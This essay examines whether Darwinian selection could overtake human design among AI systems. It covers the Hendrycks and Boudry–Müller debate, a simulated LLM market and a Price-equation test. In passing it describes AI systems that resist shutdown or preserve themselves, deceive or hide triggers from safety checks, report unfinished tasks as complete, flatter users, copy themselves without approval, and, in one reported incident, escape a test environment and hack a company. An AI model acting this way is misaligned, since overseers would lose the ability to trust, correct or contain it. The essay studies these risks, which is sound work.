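# Conditions under which selection could overtake human design in AI populations

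## Design, breeding and natural selection in AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems form lines of descent. A company trains a model, runs many copies of it, revises it, and some months later replaces it with a newer one that keeps some of the old one's traits, such as skill at writing code or a habit of apologising, and drops the rest. Over several rounds, some traits become common among the systems in use and others disappear. So far, the people who build the systems have mostly decided which traits stay. Biologists have a well-developed theory of how traits spread through a population when nobody chooses them, and biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much of that theory will come to apply to AI.

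### How one model becomes many

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code and commands to other software. Its core is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. The network's behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between units, which are numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on examples they have picked, or they let it attempt tasks and reward the outputs they like.

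Training produces a set of files. Producing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same survey, while copying the files costs almost nothing. Running the copies takes chips and electricity. Each running copy is called an instance, and a popular model has a great many instances at any moment, all with the same weights.

An instance by itself only turns an input into an output, so developers surround it with other software. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat window, filters and web access. When the added software lets the model make plans, use tools and keep notes, the system is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on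 its surroundings, for instance by handing work to other agents. The prompts, memory, tools and code around the model are called its scaffold.

A trait can be in a system's weights or its scaffold, and it can pass to another system in several ways. Copying the weights is the most exact. Someone who fine-tunes a copy of a model creates a variant, a version that differs from its parent in some trait that further copies will tend to keep. Such a trait is heritable, and systems that descend from one another in this way form a lineage.

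Models can also pass on traits through training data, though less exactly than through copied weights. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by training it on the teacher's outputs, without copying any weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Data may even carry traits that a reader would not find in it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats, had it write sequences of numbers, removed everything else from its output, and fine-tuned a student on the numbers. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

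It is unclear how much weight this result deserves. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models and found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, but vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on giving the student the same opening instructions in the test as in training. In one run with wolves in place of cats, the student named a wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched and in 12.9% when the test left them out, against a baseline of 8.9%. They could not check the OpenAI models on which Cloud and colleagues had seen the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Ordinary distillation does not depend on this effect.

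Prompts and memory are even easier to pass on, because they are mostly plain text. If an agent finds a way around an obstacle and records it in a shared file, every instance that later reads the file can use the trick without any training. Animals mostly cannot pass on through their genes what they learned in life. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* lists the inheritance of acquired traits among the reasons AI could evolve faster than organisms do. Traits can also cross between unrelated lineages, as when one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model, so AI lineages can merge as well as split.

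### Three ways for a trait to spread

Evolution by selection requires three conditions, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: members of a population differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the respects in which the parents differed (heredity), and some variants leave more offspring than others because of those differences (differential reproduction). These conditions don't require DNA, and they can be met whether a farmer or a drought determines which parents breed. Small advantages compound. If two variants start out equally common, and one leaves an average of 1.1 copies per round while the other leaves exactly one, the first outnumbers the second by about 117 to 1 after fifty rounds. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied Lewontin's conditions to populations of AI agents. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich,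 in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that a population can meet the conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and that the conditions alone don't determine what kind of creature will result.

That depends on the process at work, and there are at least three that could make a trait common among AI systems.

Design is the simplest of the three processes. For example, a developer who wants a model to read medical scans better fine-tunes it on a large collection of radiological images. The model gains the skill because the developer wanted it and knew how to produce it. This requires only one model and one change, without competition in a population.

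In breeding, the developer makes many variants, often with little idea of what each change will do, and keeps the ones that score well. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes an experimental program from 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine, that works roughly this way. In each cycle, the program takes one coding agent from an archive, has a language model write an altered version, and runs the new version on two sets of programming tests, one of bugs to fix and one of coding exercises. Success on the tests largely determines which agents become parents of further versions. People don't write the improvements, but they chose the tests and so decided what counts as an improvement.

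In natural selection, variants spread because of what they do in their environment, not because they pass a test someone has set. The standard digital example is Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s in which short programs copy themselves inside a shared computer memory and compete for space and processor time. A program that copies itself faster becomes more common, and so does a parasite, which saves work by running a neighbour's copying code instead of its own. Parasites appeared in Tierra, followed by parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

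Real cases will often mix design, breeding and natural selection, partly because the designer need not be human. Harris (2026) built a mathematical model of AI systems that design their own descendants. Biological mutations are random, but in this model existing programs deliberately design the new variants. People keep partial control over which variants flourish by deciding how much of a limited supply of computing each program gets.

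### Breeders and ecosystems

In an April 2026 paper, whose abstract The Living Library reprints, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two ways selection could act on AI systems. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry and Friederich had earlier made nearly the same distinction, using the terms "domesticated" and "feral".

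Dogs are a familiar example of selection controlled by people. Biologists usually count an animal population as domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that measure, most dog breeds are domesticated, but house cats are only partly so because most find their own mates. People bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and they killed dogs that attacked humans or kept those dogs from breeding. All of Lewontin's conditions were met, yet the result was the opposite of the selfish creature that people tend to associate with evolution. Human control of breeding does not guarantee a harmless animal, however, because people can select for dangerous traits, as some breeders did to produce fighting dogs.

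Antibiotic resistance, unlike dog breeding, shows that people can strongly influence selection without controlling it. A doctor prescribes an antibiotic to kill bacteria. If a few survive because of a heritable difference, they leave most of the descendants, and the next infection is harder to treat. Bacteria can also pick up resistance genes from quite different lineages, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out, so a strain can become resistant without the right mutation arising in its own line. The doctor affects the population as strongly as any dog breeder does, but doesn't choose which traits spread. A company could likewise have a great deal of influence over selection among AI systems and very little control over it.

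In the breeder scenario, people both set the selection criteria and control reproduction, but a laboratory could do one without the other. It might let agents copy themselves freely, then score them all and delete the worst. Or it might approve every copy by hand but approve whatever sells. Neither case fits neatly into the breeder or the ecosystem scenario. There is already a similar dispute over the Darwin Gödel Machine. Müller and his co-authors cite it among the techniques that move slightly towards the ecosystem scenario, while Boudry answers that it remains breeding as long as people set the benchmarks.

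### Three different losses of control

People who worry that humans are "losing control" of AI evolution may have any of three things in mind.

The first is that the original developer loses control to other people. This happens whenever a company publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, run and change. The company cannot recall the model, and the model's safeguards are easier to remove than those of one that stays on the company's own servers. Someone who dislikes the model's refusals can train them away and publish the result as a derivative model. The original developer no longer has a say, but a person still chose the new trait and other people choose whether to download the derivative, so the population as a whole is still being bred, by more breeders. Boudry compares this to the history of dogs and crops, which came from the separate decisions of thousands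 of breeders with no central programme.

In a second kind of loss of control, each developer still controls its own product, but no developer controls the overall direction. Suppose five firms sell AI assistants, and each keeps whichever version its customers return to most. Customers return slightly more often to an assistant that flatters them. After several releases all five assistants flatter, though no firm intended this, and any firm that corrects the fault alone loses customers to the other four. Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can produce results that no participant intended, but deny that this makes it the same as blind selection. Darwin described a similar process, which he called "unconscious selection" and placed between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which keepers change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning to change it. In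 the five-firm example a human approves each release, so checking whether humans still approve releases would not reveal the problem.

The third loss differs in kind from the others, because reproduction no longer needs people. An agent that could copy its weights to a new machine, start the copy and pay for the computing would multiply without anyone's approval. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and compare it to the spread of computer viruses. Copying alone is not sufficient for evolution, however, and most computer viruses make identical copies, which leaves selection no variation to act on. Evolution without people could also be deliberate. Systems that understood their own construction might plan their descendants, much as the programs in Harris's model do, and they would then set the criteria for success.

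AI safety researchers usually mean something somewhat different by "loss of control" than any of these three losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A single system that escaped and never copied itself would fit that description, even though no selection was involved. The programs in Tierra reproduce without human help, but they do not fit it because the experimenter can turn off the computer. Any of the three losses can make the others more likely. For example, an agent can start copying itself more easily if somebody has already published its weights.

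Researchers disagree about how close any of this is to an ecosystem scenario. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that current systems' ability to copy themselves already allows a transition to it, while Boudry thinks they overstate the danger. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say it will be hard to govern by until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. One difficulty is that a single system can fall on both sides at once. A kennel owner chooses the puppies' coats while an infection selects for their immunity. Similarly, a company may select for an assistant's programming skill by testing it, customers may unintentionally determine how much it flatters, and a third trait may become common only because the instances that have it are harder to shut down.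 The scenarios describe whole populations, but who or what determines whether a trait spreads can differ from one trait to the next, so each trait has to be assessed separately.

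## The argument over whether human control will last

Researchers who rely on largely the same biology disagree about whether humans will keep control of AI evolution. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects competition to end human control of selection. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich expect people to keep control as long as they decide which systems to copy. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think people have control now but could lose it soon. Direct evidence is still thin and readers will interpret it according to what they already expect, so it helps to know which premises each forecast needs.

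### Competition as the selecting force

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The case for the first premise starts with competition among firms and among armed forces. An AI agent that works more cheaply than an employee gets more of the work. At first people check its output. After months or years of finding nothing to correct, they save money by no longer checking, and they replace detailed instructions with open-ended assignments that may require access to bank accounts or authority over other agents. A firm that refuses to delegate falls behind its competitors that delegate. In this account, people lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. If AI systems later run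 the projects that develop new AI systems, people lose influence over the next generation too.

To support the second premise, Hendrycks compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law is an advantage, and buyers who look only at results will prefer it. Evolution does produce cooperation in some circumstances, such as between relatives or partners who return favours, but Boudry and Friederich summarise Hendrycks as arguing that those circumstances are unlikely to hold for AI systems that surpass people in every kind of thinking. One careful developer can't prevent this outcome, because others will build less scrupulous agents that outcompete its own. Hendrycks allows that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition.

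"Selfish" here is a technical term for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, gets into grazing animals without any plan by making an infected ant climb a blade of grass. Using this broad definition, Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Examples of competition favouring selfish AI in this sense are easy to find, but they are weak evidence that competition favours systems that would resist being switched off.

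The economist Tyler Cowen thought the argument was not rigorous enough to support its conclusion. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% and asked for a formal model of the kind biologists and economists routinely build. Hendrycks does cite the Price equation, which describes how a trait becomes more common when the individuals that have it leave more descendants. But the equation applies to both docile and ruthless traits, so it cannot show which traits people will copy.

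The first of two assumptions Cowen wanted in any model is that people will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. Hendrycks's observation that a product can spread by being useful or by only appearing useful is a partial answer. A model would need to include how well users can tell the difference.

Cowen's second assumption is that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which one party ties another's pay to results because it cannot fully observe the other's work. He suggested that such contracts might get ideal results from an AI that is indifferent to risk and somewhat less effort from one that avoids it. If the AI did no work, people might stop investing in it. All of this requires that people can still withhold whatever the AI is working for.

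Formal models have since appeared, including the one by Harris described earlier. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats three processes separately: selection among existing variants, the inheritance of learned improvements, and agents' own decisions about how much effort to spend searching for new ones. Researchers can use models like these to identify which assumption the conclusion depends on, but they still have to find out whether that assumption is true of the AI market.

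### Foresight and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He shows that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but dogs bred in a kennel also meet them. His prediction of selfishness relies on blind selection, when nobody is choosing. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory, but argue that the difference is decisive for predicting what sort of creature will result.

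Boudry and Friederich describe how far AI is from blind selection using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space," which places evolving populations along several dimensions. In the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, offspring inherit from one or two parents, copying is accurate but imperfect, and small changes accumulate gradually. AI development differs because companies borrow from one another and sometimes redesign a system in one large step. The biggest difference is foresight. Developers can anticipate the effects of many changes before making them, and they choose which of the resulting systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich think choosing what to keep matters more than anticipating the effects of changes, since a breeder with a clear aim can shape a population even when the variation is random. The more foresight directs the process, the less reason there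 is to expect the traits that blind selection produces.

They test this against the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and because regulators and courts punish failures. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security lapses at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competing operators would neglect safety.

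Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from these cases. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI could cause harm in many ways, some of which nobody has thought of. Engineers also understand reactors better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI may be harder to regulate, but see no reason why this would favour selfishness in particular. The aviation example supports the claim that competition can reward safety when buyers can see the danger and someone holds the seller responsible for it. Hendrycks could accept this and still doubt that either condition will hold for AI.

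An obvious objection to the comparison with domestic animals is that a dog doesn't know what its breeder is looking for, while an intelligent AI might work it out and pretend to have the right traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would pretend only if it already had selfish aims, so the pretence can't explain where the aims came from. For natural selection to produce them, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without provoking developers to select against the change. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it is little help to a developer whose system has acquired such aims in some other way. According to the "instrumental convergence" argument, for example, nearly any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument outside the scope of their paper.

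Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed over many generations, they would expect some of the systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off. This prediction would not apply to systems that planned their own descendants, but those systems would still end human control. A reader could therefore accept the whole case against blind selection and still expect people to lose control.

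### Selecting for intelligence

In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution (abstract on The Living Library). They think reaching this stage may matter more than reaching human-level intelligence, because evolving systems could be dangerous long before they were that clever. Szathmáry is known for his work on "major transitions", the rare changes in how life is organised, such as the origin of many-celled organisms. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he warns that evolvable AI could replace or dominate humans in a new transition.

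Their main objection to the comparison with domestication, which Boudry quotes, is that farmers and AI developers select for different kinds of traits. Farmers chose animals and crops for traits such as fur colour, milk taste or stalk size. Breeding a cow for better milk does not make it better at escaping. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely because humans have more of that ability. Each successful round of selection may therefore narrow the cognitive gap that lets developers control AI systems.

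Dogs fit this argument less well than cows, because breeders selected dogs directly for obedience. AI developers also select for obedience, but they simultaneously select for abilities that no dog breeder sought, such as writing software and planning for weeks. It is uncertain whether obedience or ability would prevail if the two conflicted.

Boudry answers that greater ability does not bring a wish to dominate. Chess programs have improved for decades and now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. In his view, a drive for self-preservation has to come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a point in his paper with Friederich limits the chess example. They describe a chess program's goal as narrow and conditional, and note that the program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. They also expect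 developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do understand their own situation, since such systems will be more powerful. Unlike skill at chess, skill at programming and planning might help a program evade its owner.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested the general worry that selection for one trait can change another that nobody is selecting. The experiment ran populations of twenty agents for 25 rounds of arithmetic. All the agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token,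 or fragment of text, that they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model created its replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rule or their own results.

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market. In the market that charged for text, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though nobody had penalised accuracy. The model does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, so removing wordy agents also removed accurate ones. To check whether the rewriting itself was responsible, the researchers ran a third population without payments, in which they removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy there rose from 38% to 67%, a change too uncertain to distinguish from chance but clearly not a collapse.

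This supports part of the argument by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. People set the rules of the market, yet selection spread a trait they had not asked for. But Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose two traits with a known connection, and bad arithmetic is very different from escaping human control. The first market also shows that selectors can get the trait they want if they reward it directly. Researchers have yet to measure whether ability and controllability are connected in a similar way and, if so, whether one rises or falls as the other increases.

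The two sides also disagree about how many people are doing the selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say an AI company may select for docility while a platform using its models selects for engagement or for getting past filters, so selfish traits return later. Boudry describes this as breeding by people with bad intentions and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. He adds that breeders with different preferences are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. His point about diversity is reasonable, but calling the process breeding does not make it easier to stop.

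### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". Müller and colleagues published a reply on 2 July 2026, which Boudry answered in another essay, *What Does AI Want?* Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, and they mostly disagree about how close it is.

One dispute is over how risky it is to breed AI systems that their makers don't understand. Müller and colleagues argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, yet a hundred million uses would produce roughly a hundred failures. Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk,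 but points out that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. His paper with Friederich also mentions potato breeders who accidentally produced poisonous plants. Farmers can stop growing such a plant, so the precedent is reassuring about AI only if the first serious failure is survivable and developers can still withdraw the system afterwards.

The disagreement about deception is harder to resolve because the two sides use the word differently. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive systems gain leverage over people, which could help the systems acquire further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry uses the biological meaning, in which a false signal benefits the survival or reproduction of whatever sends it. Genes for deceptive markings on a moth's wings, for example, spread because the markings fool predators. He argues that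 a language model in use is different because its future copying does not depend on whether it fools anyone. In his view, it writes deceptive text because it learned from human writing, just as it can profess love when a user puts it in a romance.

Boudry found support in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay by Eric Drexler (2025), an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler argues that people's intuitions about intelligence come from minds that biological evolution produced. In passages that Boudry quotes, Drexler says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, whereas in nature whole organisms struggle to survive. He also describes AI systems made up of dozens of models, each started for a brief task, with no lasting entity that could have interests of its own.

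This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training gives models an animal-like drive to survive, but a weaker reason to dismiss deception. Suppose an assistant that reports an unfinished task as complete gets better ratings than one that admits failure. If developers train on those ratings, the parameters that produce the false report will spread, even though no lasting self benefits. Hendrycks's distinction between being useful and appearing useful covers this case, so the claim that a model's success at misleading people never affects what developers copy is too strong.

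Some readers of Boudry's essay objected that agents are starting to pursue goals for longer. They cited a recent incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader called their behaviour functional self-preservation. But an agent might evade detection only because doing so helps with its task, so the incident is better evidence of the harm that short-lived agents can do than of selection for survival.

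On regulation, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that caution can also cause deaths. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and several countries suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots that Covid caused far more often. He still accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may justify a special rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

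The remaining disagreement over policy is real but narrower than the rhetoric suggests. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want AI reproduction to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", which seems hard to reconcile with open-weight models. Boudry, by contrast, is fairly comfortable with many independent breeders.

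Boudry and Müller and colleagues also disagreed about a phrase in the PNAS paper, which asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry took this as a comparison with the virus behind Covid-19, and objected that the virus's ancestors had undergone hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, whereas people have domesticated AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant that the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and notes that many epidemiologists had considered influenza the most likely threat. Neither reading of the analogy helps to estimate how near AI is to uncontrolled evolution. Boudry thinks it will be very hard to predict which feral AIs would cause trouble, which should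 make anyone, including him, less confident about the timing.

### What the answer depends on

Much of the disagreement is about who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich are confident that human control will last because people decide which systems to develop and release. They note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing in the wild. Müller and colleagues point to the self-copying mentioned earlier. The two sides would also interpret some cases differently. If a company could reject a system only by going out of business, Boudry and Friederich would still call the system domesticated, while Hendrycks would say that competition had selected it.

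The argument also depends on whether the abilities that developers select make their systems harder to control. Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies to improve alignment, meaning how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want, and that newer models score better on tests of it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry respond that models can hide deceptive behaviour and dangerous triggers from ordinary safety checks. Both could be right, since a model's average behaviour may improve while its rare failures become harder to find. In that case, rising scores on standard tests would fit either forecast about human control, and a better test would look for faults that someone had deliberately hidden.

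The remaining question is how quickly selfish drives could emerge. Boudry thinks this would take thousands of generations of blind selection. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves up to thousands of times an hour. These claims are compatible, but the time required depends on the length of a generation. Ten thousand generations would take 5,000 years with a new model every six months, but only ten hours at a thousand generations per hour. Developers cannot train a leading model from scratch anywhere near that fast, but an agent's prompts and memory can change in seconds, and Pilgrim and colleagues' agents became bad at arithmetic within 25 rounds. Losing accuracy is a much simpler change than acquiring a drive to survive, so we can't infer from their result how long such a drive would take to emerge.

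Müller and colleagues warn against confident timetables, because AI companies disclose too little and progress may speed up further progress. Boudry expects that people would cope even if some systems escaped human control, much as security experts have kept up with computer viruses for decades. He makes an exception for a rogue system that improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

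## How to tell selection from design

Flattery could become more common among AI assistants in use because developers or users copied the flattering versions more, or because somebody retrained assistants that had not flattered before. Biologists separate possibilities like these with the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in his argument about selfish AI.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory late in his career, published the equation in 1970. It describes how the average value of a trait changes from a population of parents to a population of offspring. Part of the change arises because some parents leave more offspring than others, and the rest arises because offspring differ from their parents. In symbols:

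Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is one parent's value for the trait, z̄ is the average of z over all parents, w is the number of copies a parent leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a parent's trait value and that of its copies. E means "the average of". Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w times z, minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies and negative when they leave fewer. If an instance either has the trait or lacks it, z is 1 or 0, and z̄ is the share of instances that have it.

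All of this follows from the definitions. The average among the offspring is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, because a parent with three copies counts three times, and subtracting z̄ gives the right-hand side. The equation can't be used to forecast anything, because somebody has to count the copies first. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, mentions critics who liken it to the footballers' joke that a team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. He answers that a child learning the game needs to know that. In his view, the equation is useful because it defines selection for any population, living or not.

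### Developer selection and outside selection

To apply the equation to AI, split each instance's copies into d, the copies that follow from developers' decisions, and o, all the others. The others include copies that downloaders make, copies that customers make of an agent they like, and copies that an agent starts by itself. Covariances add, so the equation becomes:

Δz̄ = Cov(d, z)/w̄ + Cov(o, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

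The part with d is developer selection, and the part with o is outside selection. The remaining part covers changes between parent and copy. Some of these are developers' corrections, such as retraining or a rewritten prompt. Others, such as habits an agent picks up from its users, are not made by developers, so anyone applying the test has to record them separately.

Selection has overtaken design for a given trait when outside selection moves the trait against the developers' aim and outweighs developer selection and developers' corrections combined. A trait that developers have no view about can't meet this condition, however widely it spreads. Habits learned from users could also defeat the developers' aim, but that would be a different failure, because it can happen without any variant leaving more copies than another.

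Biologists have made this kind of separation with wild pike in Windermere, an English lake. In *Four decades of opposing natural and human-induced artificial selection*, Carlson, Edeline and colleagues (2007) measured natural selection, which tended to favour large fish, separately from the effect of fishing, which worked against it. In *Trait changes in a harvested population are driven by a dynamic tug-of-war*, Edeline, Carlson and colleagues (2007) used 50 years of records on individual pike and found that the fish changed in the direction of whichever force was stronger. The comparison with AI is imperfect because people who fish aren't usually trying to breed smaller pike, but the 50 years of records suggest how much record-keeping the test may need.

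### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of 100 instances, half have a trait that their developers dislike. In each cycle the developers make an average of 1.2 copies of each instance without the trait and 0.8 of each instance with it. Outside channels add some more, and the copies replace the originals.

| | Without the trait | With the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Instances at the start | 50 | 50 |
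| Developers' copies per instance | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Outside copies per instance, small channels | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Instances after one cycle, small channels | 65 | 55 |
| Outside copies per instance, large channels | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Instances after one cycle, large channels | 70 | 90 |

With small outside channels, the trait's share falls from 50% to 45.8%. Developer selection lowers it by 8.3 percentage points and outside selection raises it by 4.2, so developers still determine which way the share moves. But the number of instances with the trait grows from 50 to 55, and that number matters more than the share if a single bad instance can do serious damage. The Price equation leaves out changes in population size, and *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* proposes adding them.

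If the outside channels grow while developers copy exactly as before, the share of instances with the trait rises to 56.25%. Outside selection adds 12.5 percentage points, and developer selection subtracts 6.25, less than before because the same copies now make up a smaller part of a larger population. If nothing else changed, more than 92% of instances would have the trait after ten cycles. Developers make 0.4 more copies of an instance without the trait than of one with it, so the share rises once outside channels make over 0.4 more copies of an instance with the trait than of one without it. That outside difference was 0.2 at first and 0.8 after the channels grew.

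To hold the share at 50%, the developers must retrain 10 of the 90 new carriers, or one in nine, which leaves 80 carriers and 80 non-carriers. If they deleted carriers instead, they would have to delete 20, and this would count as developer selection, not correction. Either way, they must act again in the next cycle because the outside advantage remains. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the same kind of balance in biology, where selection often improves a trait while imperfect inheritance degrades it. Retraining more than two in nine carriers every cycle would eventually eliminate the trait, provided the carriers that developers miss are no better than the others at escaping the next check.

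### Choosing what to count

According to Gardner, anyone who claims that selection is happening has to specify the unit, the population it belongs to, the trait, and the measure of success. For AI, success is the number of copies over some cycle, so they also have to specify the cycle's length, and different choices can reverse the result.

Whether a trait is becoming more common can depend on which population is counted. Suppose two firms run 100 instances each, and an unwanted trait is present in 20% of the first firm's instances and 80% of the second's. Both firms work to reduce the trait and bring it down to 15% and 75%, but the second firm also triples its number of instances. The combined share then rises from 50% to 60%. A firm that wants to know whether its own controls work should count its own instances, but a regulator who wants to know what the public is using has to count both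 firms' instances.

A wide population also includes newcomers without parents, such as a model that a new company trains from scratch. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025) faced a similar problem in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, a study of 23,162 works of fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. They asked whether topics became popular because established authors changed their subjects or because new authors replaced old ones. They added a term to the Price equation for authors who entered the population, alongside the terms for authors who left and authors who changed. Replacement mattered more than individual change, and entrances had almost twice the effect of exits. They first tested the method on simulated careers in which they already knew the cause, and researchers could do the same for AI. Sobchuk and Beheim also warn that researchers can keep adding terms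 indefinitely, and that terms without a clear justification can produce spurious findings.

The usual unit is the instance, but an instance that answers one question and stops is hardly equal to an agent that works for a month. Gardner's version of the equation allows units to have different weights, so one could weight instances by running time or by the number of people they serve. The trait must be something an observer can measure the same way in parents and copies, such as the percentage of users' wrong answers that an assistant endorses; "selfishness" is too loose. The population must also vary in the trait. If every instance runs the same model weights with the same prompt, the covariance is zero, even if users would strongly prefer an alternative.

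A reasonable cycle length is one full round of the developers' own decisions. If a company corrects its models every three months, outside selection will appear to dominate in nearly every weekly count, but the correction will then undo most of its effect. Averaging over several years, however, could hide a loss of control that lasted six months. In small populations, chance alone can change the share in any one cycle.

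### When a number stands for a cause

A covariance shows that instances with a trait left more copies, but not that the trait was the reason. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, borrow a distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober. There is selection *of* a trait whenever it is associated with more copying, but selection *for* it only when it causes the copying. In the simulated market that charged agents for every token, there was selection of bad arithmetic and selection for short answers, so someone who looked only at the covariance might wrongly conclude that the market rewarded mistakes.

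Even when a cause is real, the size of its effect depends on the comparison. Okasha and Otsuka suggest imagining the population without the cause while changing as little else as possible. In the worked example, if the large outside channels had made just as many copies, an average of 0.6 per instance, but had ignored the trait, the share would have fallen to 43.75%. That is 12.5 points below the actual result, which matches the figure for outside selection. If the channels had not existed, the share would have fallen to 40%, which is 16.25 points below the actual result. A regulator considering whether to close a channel needs the larger figure.

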